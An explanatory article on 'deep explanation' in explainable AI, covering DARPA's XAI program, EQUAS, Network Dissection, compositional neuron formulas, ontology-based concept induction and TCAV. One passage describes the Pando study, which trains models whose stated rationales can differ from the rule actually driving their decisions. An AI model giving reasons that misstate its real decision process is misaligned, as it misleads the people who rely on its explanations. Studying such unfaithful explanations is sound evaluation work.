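# Deep explanation: hybrid systems that extract semantic concepts from neural networks

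## What does "deep explanation" mean?

Deep explanation is a family of methods that modify a deep neural network, or combine it with another method, so that it produces features, representations or explanations that the people who rely on it can understand. The name comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which invited proposals in August 2016 for a four-year program on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed deep explanation as one of three possible strategies, alongside interpretable models and model induction.

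### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and outputs a single number, its activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is an offset and f is a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which the next layer takes as its input. A network with many layers is called deep. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as bicycle, motorcycle or dog.

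During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the right answers on labelled examples and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The labels give only the final answers and don't mention wheels or handlebars, so a middle layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers with no description of what each one means. Larger networks are even harder to interpret. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that deep networks are called black boxes because they have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

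The numbers do have some order, though. David Gunning, who managed the DARPA program, gave a general audience the usual picture, in which neurons in the first layer respond to simple shapes, those in the second to more complex structures, and those in the last to abstract concepts (Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Much of deep explanation depends on that picture being roughly right. If a late layer separates photographs with wheels from those without, a researcher can look for the part of the layer that does this and label it "wheel".

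In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "wheel" or "striped". A single neuron may track the concept, or the concept may correspond to a concept direction, a particular mixture of neurons along which it becomes stronger. To find either, researchers need a probe dataset of examples labelled for the concept itself, such as photographs with and without wheels. These examples often come from a different source than the training data.

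A symbolic method applies explicit rules to discrete named items. It may use logic, a computer program, or an ontology (a structured vocabulary of kinds of things and their relations). "If an object has two wheels and handlebars, it is a bicycle" is a symbolic rule, and anyone can read it, dispute it and change it. Early AI systems ran on such rules and, as DARPA recalled in its call, could print a trace of their inference steps, which became the basis for an explanation. But they were too expensive to build and failed in messy real-world conditions. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) dates the idea of an inherently transparent system to a 1958 paper by John McCarthy. It attributes the decline of expert systems in the 1990s to the difficulty of capturing what experts know but seldom put into words. Neural networks avoid this work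 by learning from examples, but they don't produce a trace of inference steps that could be used to explain their outputs.

### DARPA's three strategies

The program began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. It was meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) restated the three strategies and reported on the teams' progress.

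Developers can train an interpretable model instead of an opaque network. A person can read the model's structure, so the model serves as its own explanation. DARPA's example was the Bayesian rule list of Letham, Rudin, McCormick and Madigan (2015), an ordered series of if-then statements, which they used to predict strokes.

In model induction, the developer treats the original model as a black box and experiments on it to infer an approximate model, called a surrogate, that people can understand. The example here was LIME, a 2016 system by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, which varies an input, observes how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results.

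Deep explanation keeps the deep network and works on its internal representations. DARPA pointed out that the designer of a network already chooses the training data, the layers, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the regularisation (penalties that discourage needless complexity) and the order of the training examples. The designer might make those choices with readable representations in mind. The call then named three lines of existing work, which differ a good deal in what they deliver.

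One technique was to visualise a network's layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used deconvolutional networks, which run activations backwards towards the pixels to produce an image of the pattern that activated a given part of the network. The output is an image, so the viewer still has to name the pattern.

Other researchers had labeled the nodes of a network with semantic concepts, which are concepts whose meaning people share. The call cited Yu and colleagues (2012) and Gan and colleagues (2015) on identifying items in a scene and recounting the evidence for an event in a video.

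The remaining approach, borrowed from image captioning, was to train a second deep network to write explanations of the first, as Hendricks and colleagues had begun to do in 2016. DARPA said this could work without anyone explicitly identifying the semantic features of the original network.

EQUAS, the program's best-known example, works by naming nodes. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built it to answer questions about images. The team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network reaches a decision, EQUAS translates the activations of those neurons into a sentence. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". EQUAS also highlights the image regions associated with the neurons that most influenced the decision.

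Gunning's 2017 slides include a similar-looking sentence, which identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown. The sentence illustrates a network that learns to write explanations. The bicycle sentence takes its words from labels on neurons inside the classifier, but a separately trained network could produce the woodpecker sentence without using such labels.

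DARPA told bidders that they could combine all three strategies or propose something different, and some did combine them. Gunning's 2017 slides list the firm Charles River Analytics under both deep explanation and model induction.

### The original wording and the later definition

DARPA's 2016 call described deep explanation as the development of "modified or hybrid" deep learning techniques, so hybrids were one option among several. The techniques were to learn either features or representations that are easier to explain, or facilities for generating explanations. Gunning and Aha also write "modified or hybrid", but in their definition the techniques include the facilities rather than learn them. The shorter definition on the program's charts omits "hybrid". In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders on the day after the call appeared, Gunning (2016) refers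 only to "modified" deep learning techniques that learn explainable features.

In a different, widely repeated definition, Schwalbe and Finzel describe deep explanation as combining deep learning with other methods to create hybrid systems that produce "richer representations of what a deep neural network has ..." and enable the "extraction of underlying semantic concepts". They cite Gunning and Aha, but the sentence is their own interpretation.

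Describing deep explanation as extracting semantic concepts specifies more precisely what the systems produce. "More explainable features" could mean almost anything, including a sharper picture, whereas a reader can check a semantic concept against the world. The description also connects deep explanation to symbolic methods, since rules and ontologies operate on named concepts. For example, a method that finds a "wheel" neuron and a "handlebars" neuron and passes both to a logical rule fits the description exactly.

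Of the three routes in DARPA's call, only naming nodes fits this gloss comfortably. The gloss excludes a single network that a designer has modified through its data, layers or loss function, because such a network is not a hybrid, even though DARPA's description put this approach first. One such design is the concept bottleneck, a layer of named concept scores through which every decision must pass. The gloss also excludes visualisation without names and the use of a second network that writes explanations without identifying any features.

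DARPA asked for networks built to *learn* more explainable features, while Schwalbe and Finzel write of extracting concepts that *underlie* what a network has learned. This assumes that the concepts are already there, which may be false for a given network and concept. The network may separate bicycles from motorcycles by a statistical texture that no language has a word for, and a researcher who insists on extracting "wheel" from it will still get an answer. The broader DARPA sense is safer to use, with concept extraction as its most developed branch.

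### Does readability cost accuracy?

There would be no need to interpret a deep network if a readable model performed as well, but DARPA assumed that it usually would not. DARPA stated in its call that there *is* an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees the reverse. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously that there *seems to be* such a tension.

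Gunning's briefing graphed the assumption, with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Families of machine learning techniques lie between deep learning and decision trees. The slide labels the explainability scale "notional", meaning that positions on it were judged rather than measured.

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who co-authored the rule lists that DARPA had cited, sharply criticised this graph. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start when decisions are serious, because explanations of black boxes tend to perpetuate bad practice. Rudin objects that the graph was not generated from data and that its axes are not quantified. In later slides, Rudin asks whether the graph assumes a static dataset and a fixed evaluation metric. This question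 is more fundamental than the complaint about the axes, because extra complexity can only help or do nothing (overfitting aside) on a frozen dataset with one score to maximise, whereas in a real project people inspect the model, find that the data were wrong, and train again.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability over the full process of turning data into knowledge, and argues that interpretability often improves accuracy. It does acknowledge a narrower trade-off with sparsity, since accuracy almost always falls as a model becomes sparser (uses fewer terms or rules), most clearly in extremely small models.

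*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports one measured case that supports DARPA's view. An interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per input reached an AUC of 0.900, modestly below the black box's 0.917. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may widen where the data are high-dimensional and the relationships complex, a description that fits photographs well.

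Making a model interpretable may also require more specialist work instead of reducing its accuracy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that building an interpretable model of equal accuracy takes considerable subject expertise. The same paper quotes three physicists, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, who in 2018 expected a trade-off between performance and interpretability wherever neural networks are used. Overall, the evidence fits an accuracy gap that varies with the task and the effort put into the interpretable model, and does not support the single downward slope of DARPA's chart.

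The passage in Rudin's paper most relevant to deep explanation concerns computer vision. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in this field and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that developers can build some forms of it into the models without losing accuracy. This is close to DARPA's proposal to modify the network. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to model induction and to the kinds of deep explanation that interpret a finished network without changing it.

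DARPA's verdict at the end of the program was more optimistic than its starting assumption. In 2021 the program manager, Matt Turek, presented a slide under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance" (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). The evidence was Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team that compares the image evidence behind a decision with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the decision where the two disagree. With the same type of network underneath, accuracy rose as follows:

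| Image dataset | Conventional network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are one to three percentage points on tasks that require telling very similar classes apart. They show that tools made for explanation can also catch errors. The original question remains open, because Guided Zoom adds a check to an ordinary opaque network rather than replacing it with a readable one. Turek's presentation still included the notional graph.

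### Three ways for an explanation to be true

People who read the explanation "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars" will assume that it describes the network accurately. Writers usually call this accuracy faithfulness, but they use the word for at least three properties that require different tests.

Label accuracy is how well a neuron, direction or score tracks the property in its name. To test the "wheel" neuron, a researcher shows the network a probe dataset and checks whether the activation is high on images with wheels and low on the rest.

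Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the network it imitates. To measure it, a researcher turns the bicycle sentence into a rule, "two wheels and handlebars, therefore bicycle", runs the rule and the network on the same images, and counts how often they agree. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mean this property when they associate explainability with a proxy of the decision maker that is both accurate and comprehensible to people.

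A network uses a concept causally if changing the concept's representation inside the network changes the output as the explanation implies. For example, if a network classifies an image as a bicycle partly because it detects wheels, setting its "wheel" neuron to zero should lower the bicycle score. Charles River Analytics built its system, CAMEL, around similar experiments. According to Gunning and Aha, CAMEL searches the network for representations of user-defined concepts, systematically includes or removes those concepts, and builds a causal model of the effects. The firm tried it on pedestrian detection and on the Atari game Amidar.

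An explanation can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. For example, a hypothetical network sorts 1,000 photographs without error: 100 of bicycles, 100 of motorcycles and 800 of things with neither wheels nor handlebars. Its "wheel" and "handlebars" neurons are labelled accurately, and silencing either one lowers the bicycle score, so the explanation passes the tests of label accuracy and causal use. But motorcycles also have wheels and handlebars, so a rule that identifies bicycles by those two features calls all 200 vehicles bicycles. The rule agrees with the network on 900 of the 1,000 images, a fidelity of 90 per cent, but on only half of the images it calls bicycles. It omits whatever the network uses to distinguish bicycles from motorcycles.

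If the motorcycles are removed from the test set, fidelity rises to 100 per cent, although neither the rule nor the network has changed. A second network, just as accurate on the remaining 900 images, might recognise bicycles by the diamond shape of the frame. Its "wheel" neuron tracks wheels perfectly, but the weights from it to the bicycle score are close to zero, so silencing the neuron does not change the network's answers. For this network, the sentence has accurate labels and perfect fidelity, but it misstates why the network answered "bicycle". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* uses the philosophical term "how-possibly explanation" for such cases. A model that replicates a black box's results shows one way the black box might work, which may not be how it actually works.

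The remaining way an explanation can fail is by misnaming a concept. Suppose a third network has a neuron that responds to any circle, but it is labeled "wheel" because wheels were the only circles in the probe dataset. The network does use this neuron, and a rule based on it predicts the outputs well. But a reader who trusts the label would not guess that the network might classify two dinner plates under a pair of handlebars as a bicycle.

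It is hard to tell which of these situations applies to an ordinary network, because nobody knows the true reasons for its decisions in advance. *Pando* (2026) addresses this by planting a known decision rule in each model during training. All the models output the same kind of yes-or-no decision, but some also learn to give a rationale that matches the rule, some learn one that does not match, and some learn none. A model's decisions can therefore follow one rule while its stated reasons describe another, so good performance on the task is not evidence that the rationale is correct.

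Fidelity is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires only inputs and two sets of outputs, while testing causal use requires access to the inside of the network. For a system like EQUAS, however, label accuracy has to be established first, because the system takes the words in its sentences from the names of neurons. If "wheel" is the wrong name for a neuron, an experiment on that neuron can show that the network uses it, but not that the network uses the concept of a wheel.

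## How can a single neuron be given a name or a logical description?

A name for a neuron is a hypothesis about which images activate it. To test it, a researcher needs images in which someone has marked where the named property occurs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated both naming and testing for every neuron in a layer.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

The method works on convolutional networks, which are designed for images. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so it produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, rather than a single number. The map shows where in the image the neuron is active, and a researcher can compare those places with regions that people have labelled.

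The labelled regions come from Broden, a probe dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing image collections. They tested each neuron against 1,197 Broden concepts, from colours and textures to object parts, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the neuron's activation at every position.
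2. Set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones across the whole dataset and calculate their intersection over union (IoU).

With M for the marked pixels and L for the labelled ones, the score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

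IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels, people have labelled 80 pixels "wheel", and 40 pixels are in both sets. The union contains 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 40/140, or about 0.29. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this neuron scores about seven times the cut-off. An overlap of only seven pixels would also pass (7/173 is just over 0.04), even though the neuron's other 93 pixels would lie outside the wheel.

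The cut-off has to be low partly because of the fixed threshold. A neuron marks only about 0.5 per cent of the total area, so if a concept covers 5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed roughly 0.10 even when every active pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but passing it is weak evidence of what a particular neuron means.

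They also tested the names by showing crowd workers 15 images with the regions that activated a neuron most strongly and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the comparison covered only the 194 of 256 neurons that people had been able to interpret. Workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names for these neurons and 91 per cent of the human-written names. In the first layer they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic names, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Some disagreements resemble the case of the "wheel" neuron that responds to any circle. For example, the method returned "crosswalk" for a neuron that a human annotator had described as "horizontal lines".

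Naming individual neurons makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that they were not. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of an AlexNet layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the network classifies images exactly as before. But the rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work partly funded by DARPA's program, also concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary axes.

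How many neurons match a concept depends a good deal on training, as DARPA had supposed in its call. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues tripled the width of the last convolutional layer in a modified AlexNet and found many more detectors, though accuracy fell by half a percentage point. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no neurons for colours, presumably because its inputs contained none.

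### From names to sentences

MIT, where Bau and colleagues worked, was one of Raytheon BBN's partners on EQUAS, the question-answering system in the DARPA program. EQUAS uses the names of active neurons to build sentences like the one about the bicycle with two wheels and handlebars. As their source on naming neurons, Gunning and Aha cite an earlier paper by Zhou and colleagues (2015), in which people rather than an algorithm identified the neurons that detect objects in a scene classifier.

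A "wheel" label isn't enough to justify the words "two" and "because" in that sentence. The number has to come from a further step, such as counting separate active regions. "Because" is a claim about causal use, which a high IoU cannot support.

EQUAS also offers explanations that depend less on the names. It retrieves similar cases from the training data that support the answer, and it explains why it rejected the alternatives. Users can switch between these and the sentence, so they don't have to rely on a doubtful word alone.

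### Logical formulas for neurons

A single word is often too narrow to describe a neuron. In a network trained to recognise scenes, Network Dissection labels one neuron, unit 106, as "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that this neuron responds to sports fields in general. They replaced the single concept with a logical formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They could still use the IoU score because a formula, like a single concept, is true or false of each pixel and so marks out a region of the image.

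There are too many possible formulas to try them all. Their dataset has 1,105 concepts, so there are over a billion ways to fill just three places. They therefore used a beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each stage. It starts from single concepts, joins each candidate to further concepts with each operator, and keeps the ten results with the highest IoU. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length, which was ten concepts for most of the image experiments.

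One of their neurons has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The figures below are invented, but they show how a search could arrive at it for a neuron with 100 active pixels:

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Shared with the neuron | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 80 | 40 | 140 | 0.29 |
| water OR river | 110 | 65 | 145 | 0.45 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 80 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |

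Adding "river" brings in 30 pixels, 25 of them active. Excluding "blue" then removes another 30, of which only five were active.

For unit 106, the IoU rises from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula joins bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts and several other kinds of ground with OR, and excludes football fields and railings. Across the layer, the average IoU rises by 68 per cent, from 0.059 to 0.099, and lengthening the formulas further adds little. The overlaps are still small. If a neuron's active region and its formula's region were the same size, they would share 11 per cent of their pixels at an IoU of 0.059 and 18 per cent at 0.099.

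Mu and Andreas then asked whether a network performs better when its more interpretable neurons are active. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on just the inputs that activate it. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). They repeated the analysis on a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In that network the correlation was −0.60, so accuracy tended to be lower when the well-explained neurons were active.

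This is because the concepts available for language were mostly simple facts, such as "the word *nobody* occurs in the second sentence". No rule that simple can determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that closely fits such a rule has probably learned a quirk of the training data, and may be easy to describe because what it does is crude.

The formulas also helped the two researchers cause errors on purpose. The neuron for "nobody" pushes the language network towards "contradiction". Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the researchers changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network answered "contradiction". In the image network, the neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole". Turning the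 water blue changed the answer to "grotto", both in this network and in several others that the researchers had not analysed. Pasting an igloo into a corridor produced "clean room", because one neuron responds both to clean rooms and to ice. This change worked only on the network they had examined.

These are predictions about new inputs, so they are better evidence than the IoU scores. But the researchers built the examples by hand and chose which neurons to target. They don't report how often a formula fails to predict an error, and they warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

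### Names from an ontology

For images, the two methods described so far need pictures in which somebody has outlined each object, and compositional explanations also require the researcher to set the formula length beforehand (*CoSy*, 2024). Pascal Hitzler and colleagues at Kansas State University developed an alternative that needs only a list of the objects in each picture (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*).

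They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and examined the 64 neurons in a layer near the output. For each neuron, they ran 1,370 images through the network and formed two sets. The positive set P contains the images that activate the neuron to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and the negative set N contains those that activate it to at most 20 per cent. For example, neuron 1 has a maximum of 10.90, so images at 8.72 or above are positive and images at 2.18 or below are negative.

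A symbolic method called concept induction then looks for a class that contains the positive images and none of the negative ones. It works in description logic, a family of logics for defining classes out of other classes and relations, on which the web's standard ontology language is based. Besides P and N, it takes a body of background knowledge K, here a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The ideal result is a class expression E such that

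K ⊨ E(p) for every image p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every image n in N

where ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows logically from the knowledge on the left. If no class separates the sets perfectly, the program returns the best approximations and scores each by its coverage, the share of all the images in P and N that it places on the correct side. For neuron 1 the best class was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Some results combine two classes, such as "footboard ⊓ chain", the class of images that contain both.

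The choice of names is somewhat smaller than the two million classes suggest. An image is linked to the hierarchy only when the name of one of its listed objects exactly matches the name of a class, so only the matched classes and the broader ones above them can be used to distinguish images. But the hierarchy does allow more general names, such as "edifice", that no annotator wrote down.

Dalal and colleagues treat each result as a label hypothesis and test it on new images. They searched Google Images for "cross_walk", retrieved 233 pictures and used 186 of them for the first test. Of these, 165 (88.7 per cent) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures retrieved for other labels. They count a label as confirmed when at least 80 per cent of its pictures activate the neuron. They used the remaining 47 pictures to test statistically whether the neuron's activations rank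 higher for crosswalks than for everything else.

Images activated 50 of the 64 neurons, and 20 of those received a confirmed label. The other 30 did not, even though every label had a coverage above 0.96 on the original images. The label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new pictures activated the neuron. A class that excludes nearly everything gets high coverage because negative images usually outnumber positive ones. Some labels may also have failed because Google's pictures differ from the training photographs. For example, several of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated.

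*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, applied two other naming methods to the same network. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, to choose from 20,000 common English words, and needs no labels on the images. In the second, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and asked what set the positive ones apart.

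| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, neurons that passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct labels among those, as the paper counts them | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Distinct labels among those, counted from its tables | 18 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues rank concept induction first because it produced the most distinct labels and people can follow its reasoning, unlike that of CLIP or GPT-4. GPT-4 named more neurons, but often with scene names like "bathroom" and "living room". The network was trained to give such names as answers, so using them as neuron labels reveals little about how it reaches those answers.

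The test behind all these figures is less strict than the papers' definition suggests. Both papers define "activating" a neuron as reaching 80 per cent of its maximum, which for neuron 1 is 8.72. But in the final test they report that 91 per cent of the crosswalk pictures activated this neuron and that the median activation was 4.13, which cannot both be true under that definition. The tables fit a much lower threshold, where any activation above zero counts.

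A label can also be confirmed even if the neuron often responds to other things. Neuron 18 has three confirmed labels, "slope" from concept induction, "dining" from CLIP-Dissect and "Outdoor Scenery" from GPT-4, and all three passed the statistical test. For each label, at least two-thirds of the unrelated pictures also activated the neuron, so almost any label starts close to the 80 per cent mark. The three confirmed labels for neuron 3, "night_table", "dresser" and "Bedroom", do agree with one another. But a picture of a night table usually shows a bedroom, so the test can't show whether the neuron responds to the object or the room.

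The most recent study in this line, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), sets a stricter standard for accepting a description. It examines networks that identify crops, weeds and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often guess the answer from a small patch of background, and the researchers wanted to know what the neurons respond to in those patches. They replaced object names with measurements of edges, texture and shape, divided each measurement into ranges, and used concept induction to describe neurons in terms of those ranges. They generated the descriptions from 70 per cent of the images and tested them on the rest. A description had to show a statistically significant difference in activation and an effect of at least medium size.

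Of the 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of measurement that reached the final test, 13,164 (27.4 per cent) passed. For the cassava images, 6,046 pairs were statistically significant, but only 2,164 also met the requirement on effect size. A significance test alone, as in the 2023 and 2024 papers, would have accepted nearly three times as many.

The pass rate fell with depth, from 40.2 per cent in the middle layers to 12.0 per cent in the deepest. This fits Network Dissection's finding that textures and colours dominate early layers and objects appear later, since texture measurements would naturally describe late layers badly. The pass rate did not follow the networks' reliance on background, as the cassava networks rely on it heavily but had the lowest rate of the five datasets. The descriptions can also be hard to understand, because a range of values for an edge statistic is exactly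 defined but is hardly a concept that a farmer would recognise.

### Mixed neurons and the limits of longer formulas

The main objection to naming neurons is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues found one that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets, but their method keeps only the best-scoring label, so it omits any second concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand, and judged that 40 of the neurons, or 31 per cent, responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

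A formula with OR can list the different things a neuron responds to, and the list is sometimes useful. For example, a list that includes "igloo" might prompt someone to try pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor, which the label "clean room" alone would not suggest. However, the formula doesn't show whether its parts belong together. The parts of "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seem unrelated, but the pictures all contain vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas judged to be meaningful, 28 were of this kind, and the researchers could tell them from the mixed ones only by looking at the images.

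It is also doubtful how much of the improvement from longer formulas is real. A search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one, so raising the limit can never lower the best score, even for a neuron with random activations. Mu and Andreas calculate the score on the same probe images that they use to choose the formula, so their 68 per cent increase reflects both better description and overfitting to those images. The share of labels unique to one neuron also rises from 42 per cent with one concept to 97 per cent with three, which they take as a sign of specialisation. But with over a billion possible combinations, two neurons would rarely get the same formula even without specialisation.

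*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, criticises the two researchers for not validating the groundedness of their formulas, roughly whether they are true of the network. This is a little harsh, since the planned errors test some of the formulas on new inputs, but it is fair for the great majority. Concept induction gives more reason for caution, because most of its labels failed on new images even though they contain only one or two concepts and fitted the original images almost perfectly. Formulas of ten concepts can fit by chance far more easily. The obvious remedy is to choose them on one set of images and score them on another, as the agricultural study did.

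A better search would not remove this problem, because it would still find the best formula only for the probe dataset used. Beam search can miss that formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces an algorithm that always finds it. At the simplest setting, on 50 neurons, the algorithm took 0.08 seconds per neuron, compared with 2.77 for ordinary beam search. The same paper finds that beam search has more difficulty as the range of activations widens, which matters because the usual threshold considers only the strongest 0.5 per cent.

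Longer formulas therefore reveal polysemantic neurons but don't make them easier to understand. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that explanations of single neurons cannot detect a concept that is distributed across several neurons. If polysemantic neurons arise because concepts are distributed this way, the remedy is to look for concept directions instead of interpreting neurons one at a time, or to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once.

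## How are concepts found that are spread over many neurons?

Even if no single neuron tracks "striped", a concept direction that combines many neurons may. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can collect examples of it and look for the direction that separates them from other inputs. Without a concept in mind, the researcher has to split the activations into recurring parts and then work out what each part means.

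### Testing a concept chosen in advance

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", the user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a straight line if the layer has two neurons, and a flat surface called a hyperplane if the layer is larger. The concept activation vector is at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side. The network does not have to be retrained, and "striped" need not be among the labels it learned.

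The next step is to find out whether the network's answers are sensitive to the direction. For a picture x of a zebra, the gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast the zebra score would rise if each neuron's activation increased slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the concept vector v gives the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved a little in the striped direction:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

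Kim and colleagues call the method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. For example, take a layer with two neurons, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and four pictures of zebras:

| Picture | Gradient | Calculation | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
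| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 | −0.1 |

Two of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. Only the signs count, so the score would still be 0.5 if the first gradient were a hundred times larger.

A score is hard to interpret on its own, because the classifier returns a direction even for a random set of pictures, and that direction can easily score far from 0.5. If the gradients of all the zebra pictures are similar, nearly all of them have the same sign along almost any direction, so the score is close to 0 or 1. Random directions average 0.5 only because each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Consistently low scores also pass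 this test, and mean that strengthening the concept usually lowers the class score.

In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, some directions for "dotted" had high scores for zebras but failed this test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping directions. To separate them, the user can replace the random pictures with pictures of the competing concepts. Many published scores were computed this way, so a high score for "striped" means that moving from dots and mesh towards stripes raises the network's zebra score. The score doesn't measure how much stripes matter compared with everything else in the picture.

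The finding that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines is weak evidence that the method works, since a method that merely returned plausible answers would give the same results. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could check the answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name on many of them, and trained four networks on versions of this set that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

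The researchers also showed 50 crowd workers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The workers correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. TCAV succeeded in this experiment, although a caption and a picture are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

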